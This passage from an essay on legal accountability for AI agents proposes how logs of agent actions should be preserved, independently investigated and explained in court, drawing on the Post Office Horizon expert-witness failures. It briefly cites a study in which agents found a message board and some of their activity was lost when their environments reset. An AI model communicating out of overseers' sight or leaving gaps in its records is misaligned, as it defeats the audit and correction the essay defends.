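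Some evidence disappears even sooner. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the message board was lost when their working environments reset to an earlier state. A preservation order cannot recover such entries unless the gateway has already sent copies elsewhere. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If Larkfield lost a log through carelessness, the judge could order lesser remedies, but the bakery's owner might still lack the entry she needed.

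An investigator whom Larkfield does not choose should have access to the records. The customer contract could let a professional body or a court appoint one if Larkfield and the customer cannot agree. The investigator would decide what period to examine and what questions to ask, have read-only access to the original storage, and get records directly from the host and the witness. An arbitrator would decide whether Larkfield could keep something out of the report. The contract should also require Larkfield to supply the records of any disputed irreversible action free of charge, so that cost never prevents anyone from examining them.

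The court will also need someone to explain the system, so Larkfield should name a custodian, and a deputy in case the custodian leaves. The custodian should know what each field means, where the timestamps come from, who can change the log and which actions it doesn't record. Because the custodian works for Larkfield, an independent expert should judge whether the records are reliable.

In the Horizon cases, Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence supporting the system. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that Jenkins had not disclosed faults he knew about and that it should not use him as an expert again. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Larkfield's custodian should be trained in those duties and keep a dated list of every known fault in the logging system. Larkfield should send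 the full list with each extract. If the gateway recorded some deletions twice in March 2027, the bakery's owner should learn of it before the hearing, even if Larkfield's lawyers believe the fault did not affect her database.
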